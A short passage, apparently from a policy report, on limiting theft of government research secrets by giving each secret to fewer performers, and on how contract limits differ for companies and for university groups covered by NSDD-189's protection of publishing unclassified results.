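The government could reduce theft under any of the designs by giving each secret to fewer performers. In the earlier example, cutting the number of performers from 50 to five reduced the chance of a theft far more than halving the risk at each one.

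An agency could write such limits into an unclassified contract with a company. It would have less freedom with a university group doing fundamental research, because NSDD-189 bars restrictions on publishing unclassified results unless a statute provides for them. The agency could require the group to secure its computers, but it could not use grant conditions alone to stop the group from publishing a method stored on them.
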